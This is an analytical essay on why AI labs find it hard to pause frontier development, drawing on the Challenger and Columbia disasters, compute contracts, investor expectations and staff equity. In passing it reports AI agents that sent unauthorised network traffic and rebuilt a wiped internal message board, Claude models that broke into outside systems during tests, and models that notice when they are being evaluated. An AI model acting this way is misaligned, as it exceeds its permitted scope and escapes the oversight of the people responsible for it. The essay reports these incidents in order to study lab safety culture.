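Setting a release date for a model shifts the burden of proof to people who think it isn't ready. The lab will release it by default, instead of waiting until somebody shows that it is ready.

Suppose that, after all the tests, a safety team thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a serious flaw. A lab that releases models only when that chance is below 10% would hold this one back, while a lab that delays only when a serious flaw is more likely than not would release it. The numbers are invented, but tests of AI systems often give uncertain results, and in those cases the decision depends on whether the lab's default is to release or to delay.

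Anthropic's draft prospectus for its share offering calls a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay on pacing and Claude Sonnet 5.5 six days after that. These releases broke no commitment, because Amodei had not promised to stop releasing models, but they suggest that a change of opinion at the top has little effect on release dates already set.

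An outside review does not necessarily shift the burden of proof either. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI systems automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and questions that were too coarse. A weak argument for safety is not evidence of danger, but if the lab had to prove its case before continuing, the weakness alone would have been a reason to wait.

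OpenAI's decision in September to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is an example of the stricter rule. The model fell short of what the company wanted on staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. Amodei makes a similar claim for Anthropic in a reply that thezvi reprinted. He says Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. He thought the wait had probably used up a good part of a several-month lead. So labs can put the burden of proof on release, at least when the danger is specific and they can name the missing safeguard.

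### How people come to accept warning signs

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a slower process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, which a pair of rubber O-rings was supposed to seal. Many people concluded that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. Vaughan went through the records and found something more ordinary. The managers and engineers had mostly followed NASA's rules, but over several years they had come to regard damage to the seals as acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance:

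1. The design allowed for no damage to the O-rings. In 1981, after the second shuttle flight, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one.
2. They investigated, and tests indicated that a ring could lose a good deal more material and still seal. They judged the risk acceptable, and the shuttle kept flying.
3. When erosion appeared again in 1984, the earlier judgement served as a precedent. Damage within the tested range was now something engineers expected.
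4. In January 1985, on the coldest launch so far, gas got past a primary ring. Later that year engineers found a primary ring that had failed to seal at all and a damaged backup. NASA placed a formal restriction on further launches, then waived it flight by flight.
5. On the night before the Challenger launch, with freezing weather forecast, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). NASA managers challenged their evidence. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, overruled the engineers and approved the launch.

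A contractor normally had to show that its rocket was safe to fly, but by that last evening Thiokol's engineers had to show that theirs was unsafe. Their charts covered only the flights with seal damage, some of which had taken place in warm weather, so the link between cold and damage looked weak. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the undamaged flights and found that the seals had been damaged on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. This information had been available that evening, but nobody had put it together in the form the engineers needed.

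Rosenbacke and colleagues propose the rocket launch as a model for AI, because every station answers in turn before lift-off and one "no-go" holds the rocket. Challenger also shows how this process can fail. The officials who made the final decision never heard about the engineers' objection, because people below them had already settled it.

Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia during launch and broke open the edge of its left wing. The shuttle disintegrated on its return, and again seven people died. The design rules prohibited such debris, but foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights for which NASA had usable pictures, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance matter. While Columbia was in orbit, managers declined engineers' request for images of the wing. The investigation board wrote that NASA's culture "had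 as much to do with this accident as the foam". It found that engineers had again been expected to prove that there was danger, and that managers, some of whom had a screensaver counting down to the date, were under pressure to meet a February 2004 deadline for a part of the space station.

After Challenger, NASA redesigned the joint and set up a new safety office, but the habit of tolerating faults returned with a different part. This suggests that a lab needs to close the gap through which a model escaped, but that doing so won't change whatever led people to tolerate the gap.

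### How well the comparison fits AI

Two events at OpenAI in 2026 look similar to the pattern Vaughan described. Engineers saw unauthorised network traffic from AI agents in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. The agents had also set up a message board on one of the company's internal services. OpenAI rebuilt the service and wiped the board, but the agents built another within days of the evaluations restarting. The second event is closer to Vaughan's pattern because staff found a problem, repaired it and went on, much as Bruno did in the earlier example, whereas in the first they overlooked the signal rather than accepting it.

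Labels can also help normalise a problem. After Claude models broke into outside computer systems during tests, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a "misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later withdrew that description. An engineer who hears "misconfiguration" is likely to fix a setting without asking whether to keep training the model, a question that "misaligned goals" might raise.

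Moskovitz also mentioned that people in the labs have stopped supervising every step their AI agents take, because the agents have become more trustworthy. This may be sensible learning from experience, or it may resemble step 2 in the O-ring history, where each uneventful flight made the next one easier to approve. People could tell the two apart only by using a standard written down beforehand, and on this point the analogy starts to fail.

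NASA had such a standard, since the design permitted no erosion at all. Labs have a few equally clear rules, such as that a model under test must not reach the internet, but they have nothing comparable for most behaviour. An engineer can specify how much wear on a seal is too much, but nobody can do the same for deception in a test. AI is also harder to judge than the shuttle because labs replace their models every few months, so a good record with the old model is weaker evidence about the new one. The joint that failed in 1986 was essentially the one that had flown in 1981. And while a rubber ring behaves the same way whether or not anyone is inspecting it, Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that its models may notice when they are being evaluated, which limits what the company can learn about their safety.

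A fourth difference points the other way. In Vaughan's account, people at NASA approved the launch because they sincerely thought the risk was acceptable, whereas people at the labs say openly that the risk they are taking is not. The comparison also suffers from hindsight, because investigators study organisations that had disasters, while many others have lived with recurring faults for decades without one. So although the history of the shuttle shows how a careful organisation can drift into danger, it cannot be used to judge how far any lab has drifted.

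### Employees who want to slow down

Many employees opposed scaling culture in 2026, which suggests that it is not as strong as all this implies. More than a thousand signed the petition on pacing. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger believed the company was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", Axios reported. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to The Free Press Journal.

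Pachocki (2026), the most senior of these voices, recalled in *An Alien Mind* a night in 2023 when early results convinced two colleagues at OpenAI that reasoning models would scale, and they spent the night wondering how to alert people that machines smarter than humans would arrive in their lifetime. By September 2026, Pachocki thought that no lab understood alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. One of OpenAI's main safeguards, reading the chain of reasoning that a model writes before it answers, was becoming less effective. Pachocki expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become more common. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days before the essay appeared (Mint, *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*).

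The culture may have changed. Coxon said that executives and senior researchers had long expressed these fears in private while softening them for the press. If culture includes what people feel able to discuss at work, stating those fears under their own names is a real change. OpenAI's decisions changed too. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra and chose not to resume training the model that had reached an outside chatbot in September. Thiokol's managers, by contrast, approved the Challenger launch despite a clearer objection.

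The less hopeful reading is that staff can hold these opinions without changing what the lab does. Olson takes this view of Anthropic in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, calling the company's reasoning circular and impossible to disprove. Anthropic had written in June that slowing down would be good, but that it could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. Under that argument, greater fear of AI is as good a reason to speed up as to slow down. At OpenAI, David Robinson, who led the writing of the company's safety reports, including the one on GPT-6 Astra, resigned in October. He did not think the company was being careful enough, and Mowshowitz quotes him in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* as concluding that specific rules and new laws would not be enough without a change of culture.

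Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with a noticeably stronger safety culture than its rivals. But he has also met people there who expect to muddle through because they believe they are better at running things than everyone else, a confidence similar to that once found at NASA.

What people in the labs say appears to have changed faster than what they normally do. Most of the halts in 2026 followed a specific, visible failure, and no lab has yet stopped its whole programme because of the general worry that Hubinger and Pachocki describe. Anthropic intends to keep publishing its measurements, so outsiders will be able to see whether safety's share of research computing rises from 6%. A rise would be better evidence of a changed culture than another open letter, unless it came from relabelling other work as safety.

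## Contracts, customers and investors that assume the next model

Even if everyone at a lab wanted to slow down, the lab would still have to pay for computing power it had ordered years ahead. Its customers can move to a rival with a better model, and its investors paid a price based on expected growth. These commitments rarely forbid a pause, but they make one more expensive.

Money a lab has already spent should not affect whether it pauses. If a lab has spent $1 billion on a training run when a test reveals a danger, that money is gone whether or not the lab finishes the run, though people often treat it as a reason to finish. Money the lab still owes is also due either way, but it does matter, because a pause can reduce the income the lab needs to pay it. A lab that runs short may have to borrow on bad terms, sell shares cheaply or default.

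### What Anthropic owes

Anthropic is the clearest case, because in November 2026 it became the first company devoted mainly to frontier AI to list on a stock exchange. On 26 October it had published its S-1, the registration statement that companies file with the US securities regulator before a listing, and it amended the document on 2 and 10 November. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, 47% more than in the second quarter. Revenue for all of 2025 was $4.6 billion. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

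About $94 billion of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was an accounting charge, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Some of Anthropic's debt converts into shares, so the debt's recorded value rose as the company became more valuable, but no cash was spent.

CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reported in September that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing over a decade, according to a confidential draft of its prospectus. Anthropic would owe about 80% of that even if it used none of the computing. The total had risen to $895.4 billion by the 2 November amendment, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026), and was $900.9 billion by 10 November.

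The September and November figures measure different things. The first covered six suppliers, while the second includes purchases and leases that run as late as 2045. Larger deals with Google, Microsoft and SpaceX account for about $60 billion of the difference, and deals with Nscale and Lambda, which were not among the original six, account for another $86 billion. The remaining difference, about $230 billion, comes from other contracts. About $214 billion of the November total is uncertain because it depends on conditions such as financing and permits, or on contracts that can be terminated.

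Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* went through the S-1 contract by contract. The largest ones, with the amounts updated from Infobae, are:

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic stop paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion | Five years from delivery | Only after a default |
| Google | At least $121 billion | 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
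| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $45 billion | 2033 | Only after a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| Nscale | Up to $45 billion | 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda | About $41 billion | 2034 | Mostly not, once Lambda has secured its site |

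Labs sign such contracts because data centres take a long time to build. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a lab's computing power adds about a year to the wait. At a conference in December 2025, Amodei said that a lab that orders too little computing power cannot serve its customers, while one that orders too much could go bankrupt, according to Storyboard18's *Anthropic Chief Dario Amodei warns of AI bubble*. Anthropic had ordered too little. Muppidi and Huang's *Future in motion* describes how it ran short late that year, limited free use of its products, raised some prices and then signed a rapid series of deals.

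A lab placing orders for 2028 has to guess how good its models will be by then and how many people will pay for them. It is therefore counting on the next model and probably the one after that.

### Customers who can leave

Revenue can fall much faster than these bills. In the first nine months of 2026, 79% of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who pay for what they use. Many of them could cut or cancel their spending at any time, according to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*.

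Anthropic also depends heavily on a few customers. Two customers without long-term contracts supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* reported. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* later put the top two customers' share at about a fifth. A fifth of third-quarter revenue is $3.4 billion, six times that quarter's operating loss.

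More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A lab that released nothing for six months would have no such models to sell. It wouldn't necessarily lose 80% of its revenue, since many customers presumably moved to the newest Claude because it was available and would otherwise have kept paying for the old one. But the article also cites an Epoch AI estimate that the best freely downloadable models trail the closed ones by only about four months. After a six-month pause, a lab might be charging premium prices for something customers could get much more cheaply elsewhere.

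There is some evidence that Anthropic's business customers are loyal. As a group, they spent about nine times as much with the company in the third quarter as they had a year earlier. But Anthropic kept releasing better models during that time, so we don't know how they would behave during a pause.

### What investors paid for

At the offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, including shares and options promised to staff. That is about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, far more than investors would pay for a company they expected to stop growing.

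Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, as reported in NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. It also disclosed that it had put off pre-training a new model for more than a month to protect its models from theft. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took the whole filing to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the entire industry did. On this reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at that. But Anthropic delayed pre-training without any matching promise from rivals, which suggests that Mowshowitz's reading is too strict for short halts, though it may still be right about long ones.

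These warnings could make a later pause easier. John Coffee, a securities lawyer quoted in Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*, said that approved risk disclosures limit a company's liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes. Shareholders who had read that a pause might delay revenue would probably also struggle to argue in court that the pause surprised them.

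Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at the day's close, which forced index funds to buy, so nobody can say how much of the rise reflected approval of the delay. The delay was also short, and Anthropic had released new models three weeks before. Investors might react differently to six months without a new product. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders, but a low share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and would reduce the value of employees' shares.

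Lenders have written their growth expectations into a contract. Anthropic may pay some of its Broadcom rent by issuing up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, at 9% interest. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* reports that the rate rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, and that Broadcom may then convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. On the full amount, the higher rate adds about $1.7 billion a year. A pause that cut revenue enough would trigger the higher rate, regardless of the reason for the pause.

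Some suppliers are also investors. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought $26 billion of shares alongside Anthropic's public offering, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). A long pause could hurt these companies both as chip sellers and as shareholders, though Google and Microsoft might also gain from it because they build rival models.

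OpenAI's commitments were larger still, at $1.4 trillion in late 2025, when it was forecasting an operating loss of $74 billion for 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*. OpenAI remains private for now. Altman said in September 2026 that listing would be "ill-advised" "given everything happening with safety". The company had already indicated that it was unlikely to be ready before 2027, so holding off probably required little sacrifice. But while it stays private, it would not have to explain a pause to public shareholders every quarter.

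OpenAI halted some of its training in August despite its heavy commitments. Meta sped up that month, and the payments news site PYMNTS ran the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Meta has an enormous advertising business and could pay for idle data centres far more easily than OpenAI. If money were the main obstacle, Meta should have been more willing than OpenAI to slow down. One month's decisions at two companies are thin evidence, but they suggest that being able to afford a pause does little to make a company want one.

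### A six-month pause in numbers

Cedar, a hypothetical lab, expects $30 billion in revenue over the next six months. In the same period it owes $24 billion for computing, half of it for frontier training, and $6 billion for staff and other expenses, so it would break even.

Now Cedar stops frontier training for six months but keeps selling its existing models. Customers leave for rivals, slowly at first, and by the sixth month Cedar is losing $2 billion a month in revenue. Over the six months it keeps $24 billion of revenue and loses $6 billion. The effect on its cash depends on what its contracts let it do with the $12 billion of training computing.

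| Use of the training computing | Revenue from customers | Resale income | Bills paid | Cash after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | $30 billion | – | $30 billion | 0 |
| Idle | $24 billion | – | $30 billion | −$6 billion |
| $8 billion of it delayed | $24 billion | – | $22 billion | +$2 billion |
| Resold at half price | $24 billion | $6 billion | $30 billion | 0 |
| Used for safety research | $24 billion | – | $30 billion | −$6 billion |

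If the chips sit idle, the pause costs Cedar $6 billion in lost revenue. Cedar would have paid the $12 billion for the chips anyway, so that isn't part of the loss, but Cedar gets nothing for the money.

Delaying looks best in the table, but the table somewhat overstates the benefit because Cedar will still owe the $8 billion later, though by then it will be able to use the computing. Reselling covers the whole loss, but the most likely buyers are other AI companies. If one of them trains a frontier model on Cedar's chips, Cedar will have paid for a pause that sped up a rival. Using the computing for safety research brings in no cash, but it puts $12 billion worth of computing toward the work that the pause was meant to allow.

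The table ends before Cedar's largest losses, because Cedar still has no new model to sell when training restarts. If it needs another six months to finish one, and the lost customers stay away until then, it loses a further $12 billion, twice what it lost during the pause. If its rivals had paused too, customers would have had no better model to switch to, and Cedar would have avoided most of this loss. In the earlier model of the decision, this loss falls mainly under *qV*, the cost of losing the lead.

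A real lab might do better than Cedar at first. Serving customers made up less than a third of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026, and most of the rest went on training, research and internal use. Anthropic says customers have consistently wanted more computing than it had. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion on short-term capacity at much higher prices. During a training pause, it could use some of the freed chips to serve paying customers and buy less of this expensive capacity, for as long as people still wanted the existing models.

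### Can a rich lab afford to stop?

Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised. The share sale added about $79 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and the sale to suppliers added another $26 billion. That makes roughly $237 billion before fees, enough for Anthropic to pay the $71 billion of computing bills due in the year to September 2027 without selling anything. The objection that a rich lab can afford to stop is therefore correct for a six-month pause.

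The bills grow after that. Anthropic owes about $448 billion by the end of 2030, or about $116 billion a year after the first year. If its revenue stayed at the third quarter's pace of $68 billion a year, and its costs other than computing stayed at about $31 billion, it would have $37 billion a year left for computing, or about $157 billion over the four and a quarter years to the end of 2030. Together with the cash, Anthropic could pay about $394 billion of the $448 billion, so it would run short in 2030. About as much again is due between 2031 and 2045.

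If revenue fell by half and stayed there, the money would run out in 2029. Both estimates are rough. They don't account for new borrowing, contracts Anthropic could cancel, or the $125 billion to $150 billion of Google chips that it expects to receive from 2028 and leaves out of its total. But they show that Anthropic can easily pay for the months in which it stops. Its trouble would come later, if the pause had slowed its growth too much for it to pay the larger bills.

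### Contracts that leave room for a pause

A lab could write some of this flexibility into its contracts in advance. The most useful term would probably let a lab that halts frontier training for safety reasons postpone part of its deliveries and payments by up to a year, for a fee. Suppliers would worry that a lab might falsely claim a safety reason whenever sales were poor, so the clause could require an independent evaluator to confirm the danger and check that the lab does no frontier training in the meantime. Lenders would also have to agree. In one $63 billion deal, banks and an investment firm are financing a new company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic, and they are counting on the rent.

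A right to cancel saves money but gives up the capacity. At full delivery, the SpaceX contract costs about $3.1 billion a month. If Anthropic gave its 90 days' notice on the first day of a six-month pause, it would save roughly $9 billion, but SpaceX could then rent the chips to somebody else. With a right to resell the capacity for a limited period, a lab would get the chips back afterward. It could restrict buyers to running existing models, so that rivals couldn't use the chips to train new ones. This right would be worth more for Nvidia's chips than for Google's, because fewer companies are set up to use Google's.

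Computing contracts should also let the lab switch chips between training, customers and safety research. Anthropic already runs its computing as a single shared pool, and safety took only about 6% of its research computing in the week it measured, so there is plenty of room to shift more to safety. The lab also has to move people. During the present delay, dozens of engineers who had worked on capabilities have joined safety, security and monitoring teams, and more than 100 other employees are making the same move, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

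Loan agreements could suspend their revenue conditions during a pause that the evaluator has confirmed, so that the pause would not trigger a higher interest rate on notes like Broadcom's. A lab could offer customers lower prices in return for a minimum spend over two or three years, and promise to keep a named model running instead of promising a better one by June.

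## Pay, shares and staff who can leave

A lab that could pay all its bills during a pause would still need to keep its staff, many of whom hold most of their wealth in its shares. Labs have two main ways of paying staff in shares. A *stock option* is a right to buy a share later at a fixed price, so an option to buy at $10 gains its holder $40 if the share is worth $50. A *restricted stock unit* is a promise of a share once the employee meets certain conditions, usually working there for a set time.

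Both kinds *vest*, or become the employee's property, in stages. According to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation*, many technology companies spread vesting over four years and give no equity to people who leave in the first year. Those who leave later generally keep what has vested and forfeit the rest. While a company is private, staff can usually sell only in a tender offer, in which the company or outside investors buy shares at a set price.

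### What a pause would cost two employees

Two hypothetical employees, Dev and Elena, each earn $1 million a year at the same lab. Dev gets $200,000 in cash and $800,000 in shares, while Elena gets $800,000 in cash and $200,000 in shares. Each is halfway through a four-year share grant and has sold none of the shares. The lab then begins a pause that halves its value for at least two years.

| | Dev (mostly shares) | Elena (mostly cash) |
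|---|---|---|
| Loss on vested shares | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| Loss on shares due in the next two years | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| Pay over two years at the paused lab | $1.2 million | $1.8 million |
| Pay over two years at a rival offering the old rate | $2 million | $2 million |

Dev loses $1.6 million and Elena loses $400,000. Dev's loss on vested shares gives him a reason to oppose the pause beforehand, but no reason to leave afterwards, because he keeps those shares wherever he works. His loss on unvested shares does give him a reason to leave, because a rival can replace them at full value. He would gain $800,000 over two years by moving, four times what Elena would gain.

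When the share price falls, recent hires lose a larger fraction of the gain on their options than early employees do. If the price drops from $83 to $41.50, an early employee who can buy at 52 cents loses about half the gain, while a newcomer who can buy at $60 loses all of it. The early employee probably loses far more money, but may already have sold enough shares not to mind.

### What staff own and when they can sell

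When Anthropic listed in November 2026, its staff held options on 1.77 billion shares, at an average price of $2.91, and stock units for another 1.03 billion. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026) values these shares at $232.5 billion at the offer price, or nearly $44 million for each of the 5,300 employees. Cameron's *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (2026) calculates that a 17% rise on the first day took the total above $270 billion. If the shares fell from the offer price to half that, staff would lose about $116 billion.

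Employees' holdings vary widely around the average. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*, the share marketplace Hill estimates that about 5,100 employees hold more than $1 million each, while the research firm Sacra estimates that about 2,800 current and former staff do. Sacra counted only vested shares, which probably explains much of the gap. About $73 billion of the $119 billion in paper gains on options had vested by the end of September. Staff would forfeit the other $46 billion by leaving, along with any stock units they had not yet earned.

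Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of the IPO and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026). After that, many must use trading plans set up in advance to guard against insider trading, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026). An employee who sells the maximum both times still holds 55%. A pause that lowered the share price would therefore hurt staff more before the second sale than after it.

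OpenAI's staff also depend heavily on shares. *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var* (Dagens PS, 2026) reports that the company's British subsidiary recorded £87 million in pay and £168 million in share awards for 110 employees in 2025, so about two thirds of the total was in shares. *OpenAI-Aktie* (Walter, 2026) reports that staff sold about $7 billion of shares in the latest of several tender offers, at a company valuation of $852 billion, and that OpenAI bought them with its own money this time instead of bringing in investors.

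Anthropic first bought shares from staff itself in 2025, taking up to 20% of each person's holding and no more than $2 million, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Then, in February 2026, it lined up outside investors to buy $5 billion to $6 billion more, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic kicks off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion*. A pause can't reduce the cash staff have already received for their shares, so such sales should make them more willing to accept one. Until a sale happens, however, staff have a reason to want good news about the next model.

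### Shares as a hold over critics

Private shares also give a company power over people who have left. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose their vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth.

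Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents, some with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. Within days OpenAI dropped the terms, told former staff that their vested shares were safe and released most of them from the promise. CNBC reported the next month that OpenAI would also stop treating former staff worse than current staff in share sales. The 2026 buyback was open to both groups. Anthropic had used similar promises in some severance agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in July 2024 that the company would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns.

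OpenAI may never have used the clause, but a threat to most of a family's savings can silence people even if it is never carried out. Now that the clause is gone, former employees who still own shares have a weaker reason to stay quiet, which is that arguing convincingly for a pause lowers the value of those shares.

### Why leaders might never start a pause

*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* uses these private losses to explain why leaders are reluctant to pause. A pause does most harm to the people who build frontier models, because their projects stop and some of them lose their roles. They also tend to have high status and long-standing connections in the company, so they can rally colleagues against the decision, much as OpenAI's staff rallied behind Altman in November 2023. Some might continue capability work inside the lab despite the pause. Others might join a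 rival that is still training models, taking skills and private knowledge that help it reach dangerous capabilities sooner. Leaders who foresee this have a strong reason never to pause.

Anthropic's staff will also have formal influence. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of stock that gives employees votes on certain limited matters, and Mowshowitz concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust that elects most of the board.

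The argument depends on how many people would leave if a lab paused, and nobody seems to know. Anthropic lists the possible loss of key staff among its risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, but so do most companies. The halts of 2026 were too short to be a good test. Labs also lose people by continuing. Anthropic lost Jacob Coxon this way, and OpenAI lost David Robinson. If the main labs paused together, angry researchers would have few places to go, which is one reason *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* recommends pause commitments between companies.

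One commenter on that post expected AI to make human researchers less necessary. If that happens, staff who object to a pause will have less power to prevent it, but a rival will also be able to advance quickly without hiring them.

### Keeping staff through a pause

The post recommends warning staff early. A lab could run an internal prediction market, in which employees bet on whether a pause will happen within a given period, and warn them when a pause looks likely in the next year. At a listed company, the warning would probably count as inside information. Staff would then know that their shares might fall, but they could sell only under plans they had already set up.

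Warning employees on the day they join avoids this problem. In *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab*, Tyre suggests telling each new employee that the lab's default plan is to pause one day, and that the value of their equity "might tank" when it does. This is easy to do and may put off people who would fight a pause. But after several years of rising share prices, many of those who stayed would probably have stopped taking the warning seriously.

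Staff also need something to do during a pause. One commenter suggested giving everyone a "pause role", a research project or team to join if a pause begins, but doubted that a large company could switch much of its workforce in days or weeks. The right work would also depend on the reason for the pause, since a lab that has caught its model deceiving testers needs different experts from one that has found spies in its network. Another commenter answered that software companies reorganise all the time, and that people who run servers or clean data hardly care what the servers and data are for. Only the researchers would need new projects, and good researchers probably have safety ideas already.

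Anthropic has reassigned more than a hundred people during its current delay, which partly supports the second commenter, though moving thousands would be harder. A lab where safety was already a large part of the work could move people more easily, because they could join experienced teams.

The post suggests paid leave, possibly for several years, for people who do not want to switch. Keeping 500 researchers on salaries of $1 million each would cost $500 million a year, less than 1% of Anthropic's computing bills for the year to September 2027. Compensating each of them for a $10 million fall in the value of their shares would cost another $5 billion.

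But putting researchers on leave keeps only those who agree to stay. California law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor, so a researcher there could resign and join a rival immediately. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had paid some departing staff in Britain not to work for competitors for up to a year. Even where such arrangements are legal, they become less useful over time. As a commenter pointed out, frontier researchers are scarce largely because few people have had access to huge computing clusters, and more people will learn the work.

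The most important suggestion in the comments was to pay staff mainly in money that keeps its value if capability work stops. Another commenter agreed and proposed that labs buy back the shares they had already issued. It is too late for Anthropic to do this in full. Buying out its staff at the offer price would cost about $227 billion, nearly three times what its record share offering raised. A new lab could avoid the problem by paying cash from the start, but it might not have enough, and cash gives staff less reason to stay. Deferred cash would give them more reason to stay, because the lab would promise fixed sums on fixed dates to people who were still employed, whether or not it was training anything.

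### What banks tried

Banks faced a related problem in 2008, when many people blamed the financial crisis partly on pay that rewarded risk. Bebchuk (2009), in *Written Testimony* to the US Congress, gave the example of a bank with $100 of assets. Depositors supplied $90, bondholders $4 and a holding company $6. The holding company borrowed $2 of its $6 and raised the other $4 from its own shareholders. The bank's managers own shares in the holding company.

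Now suppose the bank can take a bet with an even chance of gaining $10 or losing $12, an average loss of $1. Shareholders would either gain $10 or lose their $4, an average gain of $3, because bondholders and depositors bear the rest of the loss. Managers paid in shares will therefore want to take the bet. If their pay instead follows the combined value of the shares and bonds, which would rise or fall by $10, they no longer gain on average. The last $2 of the loss falls on depositors, or on the government that insures them. Bebchuk would therefore also link pay to a measure of the government's expected bail-out costs, perhaps based on the price of insurance against the bank's default. Managers' pay would then reflect the full average loss of $1.

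*Regulating Bankers' Pay* (Bebchuk and Spamann, 2010) adds that giving shareholders more control over pay would not solve this, because shareholders also profit from the bet. The same is true of a lab whose shareholders collect the gains from a new model while outsiders bear much of the harm.

A second group of reforms delays the reward. Bebchuk would let shares vest each year but block their sale for a fixed time, for example by releasing a fifth of them in each of the next five years. The Cato Institute describes a stricter proposal by Sanjai Bhagat and Roberta Romano that executives hold their shares until retirement. Bebchuk objects that this would encourage the most successful executives to quit so they could sell. He also opposes release dates that executives can influence. A lab that followed this advice would never release shares at a model launch or at the end of a pause, since either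 would reward people for hurrying.

Blocked shares could still make a lab more reluctant to pause. They discourage executives from hiding long-term dangers, but executives who cannot sell their shares before a pause have more to lose from one. Deferred cash is safer because a pause would leave it intact, and the lab could still reduce or recover it after misconduct.

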